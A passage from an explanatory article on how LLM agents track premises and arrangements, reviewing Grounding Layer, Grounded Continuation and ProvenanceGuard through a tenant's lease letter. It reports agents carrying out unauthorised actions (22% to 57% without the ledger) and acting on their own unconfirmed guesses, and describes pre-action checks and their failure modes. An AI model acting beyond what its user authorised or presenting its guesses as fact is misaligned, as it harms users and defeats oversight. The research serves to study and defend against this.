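Chen and colleagues, who tested the agents Hermes and OpenJarvis, built a remedy called Grounding Layer. After each session, a language model updates a ledger of arrangements between the user and the assistant. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, the evidence for it, any limits on it and its status, which can be confirmed, scoped, pending, revised or rejected. The assistant's proposals stay pending unless the user accepts them.

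The agent receives the whole ledger ahead of its ordinary memory, with instructions to trust the ledger if they conflict. Before the agent does anything consequential, such as sending a message, its underlying model looks for a relevant entry. Under fixed rules, the action proceeds if the entry is a confirmed arrangement, but the agent must ask first if the arrangement is pending. For actions that pass, a second check retrieves six exchanges from the original dialogue and looks for proposals or revisions missing from the ledger.

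The team tested this on its own benchmark of accepted and ignored proposals, which directly measures a problem similar to the tenant's. The table shows sensitivity, the share of matched pairs in which the agent handled both proposals correctly. Random guessing would score about 0.25.

| Memory | DeepSeek alone | DeepSeek with Grounding Layer | Qwen alone | Qwen with Grounding Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
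| Whole history | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Mem0 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| A-Mem | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| MemOS | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| LangMem | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.51 |

Without the layer, agents carried out 22% to 57% of the actions that the user hadn't authorised, compared with 8% to 13% with it.

The ledger itself may not account for most of the improvement. For Qwen with MemOS, applying the rules to the existing memory raised sensitivity from 0.13 to 0.29. A version that also consulted the original dialogue, but kept no ledger, reached 0.36. The full system reached 0.41, which wasn't significantly better than the version without a ledger. For DeepSeek, the ledger raised sensitivity from 0.27 to 0.44. Checking before acting seems to help both models, but the ledger's value depends on the model.

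The benchmark also suits the method unusually well because its users accept, ignore, limit or revise each proposal, and the ledger has a status for each of those responses. Real users often continue without directly answering a proposal. For example, an assistant might offer to register someone for in-person sessions from now on, and they might reply, "Email me the schedule and the address." Under the ledger's rules, that proposal should probably stay pending, so the agent would have to ask again later.

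In the tenant's case, the layer would do nothing while the assistant was only drafting the letter in the chat. It might intervene when an agent tried to send the letter. But the ledger holds arrangements, not guesses about a lease, so the agent might find no relevant entry, and the rules don't block unrelated actions. An action also goes ahead if the rule check itself fails, which keeps the agent from stalling but is less safe.

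### Following dependencies during a conversation

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) revives truth maintenance for conversations with language models. A model called the Interpreter reads each message and labels it with one or more of eight operations, such as observing something, proposing a hypothesis, supporting or undermining one, or revising an earlier claim. An ordinary program then updates a map of the conversation. The map records who made each claim, which other claims it rests on, and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

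To check a new statement, the program finds the matching record $\alpha$ and follows its links to everything it rests on, directly or indirectly. If $\text{Dep}^*(\alpha)$ is that whole set, including $\alpha$, and $S$ is the set of claims that are active or resolved, the statement passes when

$$\text{Dep}^*(\alpha) \subseteq S.$$

Following the links in the other direction shows what loses support when someone withdraws a premise, as in the landlord ledger.

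Most of the evaluation measured how well models answered questions using the map. ReviseQA changes the facts seven times, and after each change the model must decide whether a conclusion still follows. A second test replaces many of the facts in a long list, and the model must give the current ones. "Search" in the table means the model received only the most relevant passages.

| Test | Model | Full text | Search | Dependency map |
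|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReviseQA, right after all seven changes | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8% | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| ReviseQA, right after all seven changes | GPT-4o | 16.1% | 24.2% | 34.8% |
| Current facts, one needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 38.3% | 46.3% | 97.5% |
| Current facts, one needed | GPT-4o | 40.0% | 95.0% | 97.8% |
| Current facts, several needed | Qwen2.5-7B | 5.5% | 4.0% | 64.2% |
| Current facts, several needed | GPT-4o | 6.0% | 13.0% | 73.8% |

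GPT-4o read the full text only for the shortest list. On questions that needed several facts, the program followed the links between facts for the model, which probably explains much of the gain. The program also received the updates in a structured form in these runs, but on ReviseQA, accuracy changed by only about two points when GPT-4o extracted them from ordinary text instead.

The map helped less with long open-ended conversations. On BEAM, models scored 0.249 with the map and 0.202 with search when a relevant premise had changed. When every premise still held, they scored 0.347 with the map and 0.353 with search.

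These results bear on whether a model relies on outdated premises, but they don't show whether the check catches a model's own guesses. The design suggests that it often wouldn't, because a new hypothesis enters the map as active, just like an observation, and stays active until someone undermines or revises it. The unconfirmed premise "The tenancy is month-to-month" would therefore pass the check in every reply until the tenant corrected it. A natural addition would be to require confirmation of hypotheses before consequential steps.

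The map also differs from the older systems in that it keeps a single list of supports for each claim, and a claim fails the check if any one of them is rejected. Suppose the tenant says that they have a fixed term and that the landlord's email mentions it too. If the email turns out to be about another flat, the map would flag the fixed term as unsupported, although the tenant's own statement still supports it. Doyle's approach would keep the claim, because each reason could form a separate justification.

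### Tracing an agent's action to its evidence

ProvenanceGuard, from She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, doesn't maintain a ledger. It examines each consequential action just before the agent takes it, in three stages:

1. Is this the right tool for the task? An agent that sends Daniel $30 when the user asked to request $30 from him fails here.
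2. Does each value have a source? An agent that requests $300 fails here, because nothing supports that amount.
3. Could the request reasonably mean something else? An agent told to "handle" an unpaid ticket fails here if it pays, since the user might have wanted to decline. The model that makes this check doesn't see the proposed action, so that it won't simply find reasons to approve it.

In the second stage, evidence has to come from the user's request or an earlier tool result. The assistant's own earlier remarks don't count, so its guess about the tenant wouldn't either. But if an agent used a tool to search its memory and found "rents month-to-month", that note would be a tool result and could count as evidence.

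The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with a model that judged each action in one step and with a single prompt that asked about provenance. The table gives averages over 11 models.

| Result | One-step judge | Single provenance prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a bad action, mostly underspecified requests (148 cases) | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Missed a bad action, office tasks (62 cases) | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
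| Interrupted a sound action (34 cases) | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Interrupted a successful office task (326 cases) | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

The first row measures how agents treat a guess as fact, at least within a single request, since most of these agents acted on one interpretation when the user's words allowed several. Much of the improvement came from simply asking about provenance, even in a single prompt. The agents took only about two steps per task, so the test doesn't show what happens when a guess is several turns old.

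ProvenanceGuard would do little about the tenant's letter. By design, it doesn't check text that the agent composes, such as the body of an email, because such text has no exact source. It could confirm the landlord's address but would not check the offer to leave. It also relies on the agent's own plan, so if the agent plans to offer to leave after the notice period, an email making that offer would match the plan.

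### When the record is wrong

A language model fills in most of these records, and it can write "stated" where it should write "inferred". He et al. tested several models on this kind of labelling, using an invented 13-turn conversation between engineers. Even with full definitions and a summary of the map so far, Claude Sonnet 4 labelled only 63% of turns completely correctly. On the four turns that changed the standing of a claim or introduced a new consideration, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 30%, GPT-4o 50% and Llama 3.1 8B 15%. One short conversation is a small test and these models are now old, but the turns that matter most to a ledger seem to be the hardest to label.

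People also miss unsupported claims. For *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) had three linguistics students recheck 227 turns from existing dialogue datasets, claim by claim. The students disagreed with the original label in 26.4% of turns, and in most of those they found unsupported or subjective content that earlier annotators had labeled as supported. Breaking a reply into claims may have made the students check more carefully. VISTA also lists whatever a sentence takes for granted as a separate claim, so it would list "you are on a month-to-month lease", which the tenant missed in a subordinate clause.

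A real quotation may not support the claim attached to it. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tests this by giving a model only the passage it cited and asking the original question again. If the answer changes, the passage wasn't enough. About half of the cited passages failed this test. The test is useful for facts in a document, but it could miss a consistent bias. A model that reads only "my landlord wants me out by the end of the month" might guess a month-to-month lease every time, so the passage would seem to support the guess.

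Users can also be wrong. A tenant who pays monthly might say "I'm month-to-month" without knowing what the term means, and the ledger would correctly attribute the statement to the user, even though it was false. Doyle (1983) came to prefer the name "reason maintenance" to "truth maintenance," calling it "less deceptive." The program keeps track of reasons but can't determine whether the premises are true. For an important premise, the assistant could ask the tenant to check the lease, which is better evidence than anyone's description of it.

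Users also repeat what assistants tell them. If the tenant repeats the model's phrase "month-to-month", a simple ledger would change the source from the model to the user, making the guess look better supported. Recording who introduced a premise separately from who repeated it would keep it clear that the guess came from the model.

### Cost and interruptions

Building a record can use more tokens than it saves. GPT-4o used 96,600 tokens to turn a roughly 6,000-token list of facts into a dependency map. Compared with sending the whole list each time, the map saved that many tokens after about 16 questions. It would not save tokens overall for someone who asks a chatbot three questions about a lease, but it might for a long-running personal agent.

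ProvenanceGuard averaged 3.6 model calls and $0.011 per case, compared with $0.003 for the one-step judge. It took 2.9 seconds with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 7.5 seconds with a model on the researchers' own machine. Those times are slow for checking every message in a chat but tolerable for checking a letter before sending it.

Unnecessary interruptions could be a bigger problem for users than the extra computing. If an agent misreads 50 of 1,000 requests, the error rates in the first and third rows of the table imply that ProvenanceGuard would stop about 49 of the 50, but also about 138 of the 950 that the agent read correctly. Only about a quarter of the interruptions would be justified, and users might start approving everything without reading it. The true rates could be quite different, since the 14.5% rate of unnecessary interruptions comes from only 34 cases.

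### Whether users correct what they see

Users are best placed to fix a wrong entry. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) proposes an "Assumption Ledger" in which users can inspect the source of each claim, then endorse it, dispute it or ask for clarification. If the system infers that two entries conflict, it has to ask before changing anything. This would stop an assistant from replacing one unconfirmed inference with another, as it might if the tenant mentioned a friend's one-year lease.

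*AssumptionMiner* offers a working version for code. A language model lists the assumptions behind a program, and the tool links each one to the code it affects. When the user edits an assumption, the tool rewrites the linked code. By default, it makes these links by matching words in the assumption to names in the code. Word matching would work badly for the tenant's letter, because an offer to move out might not contain the words "month-to-month".

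These designs help only if people read the list and recognise the mistake. The evaluations of MEMIR, Grounding Layer, Grounded Continuation and ProvenanceGuard didn't show users a record, so they didn't measure how many people would do both. The ChatGPT users Monteiro and colleagues interviewed wanted to correct false inferences, but about half of Baker's readers missed the error about Reagan even after a warning.

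A long list would probably make this worse. At the rate that *AssumptionMiner* reports for code, a conversation with ten tasks would produce nearly forty entries, most of them harmless. The assistant could use the "what depends on it" column to choose among them. The tenant's assistant could leave the lease type out of its answer about the deposit, which barely depends on it, and put one line directly above the letter: "This assumes you don't have a lease with an end date." This wording describes something the tenant can check and avoids the term "month-to-month."
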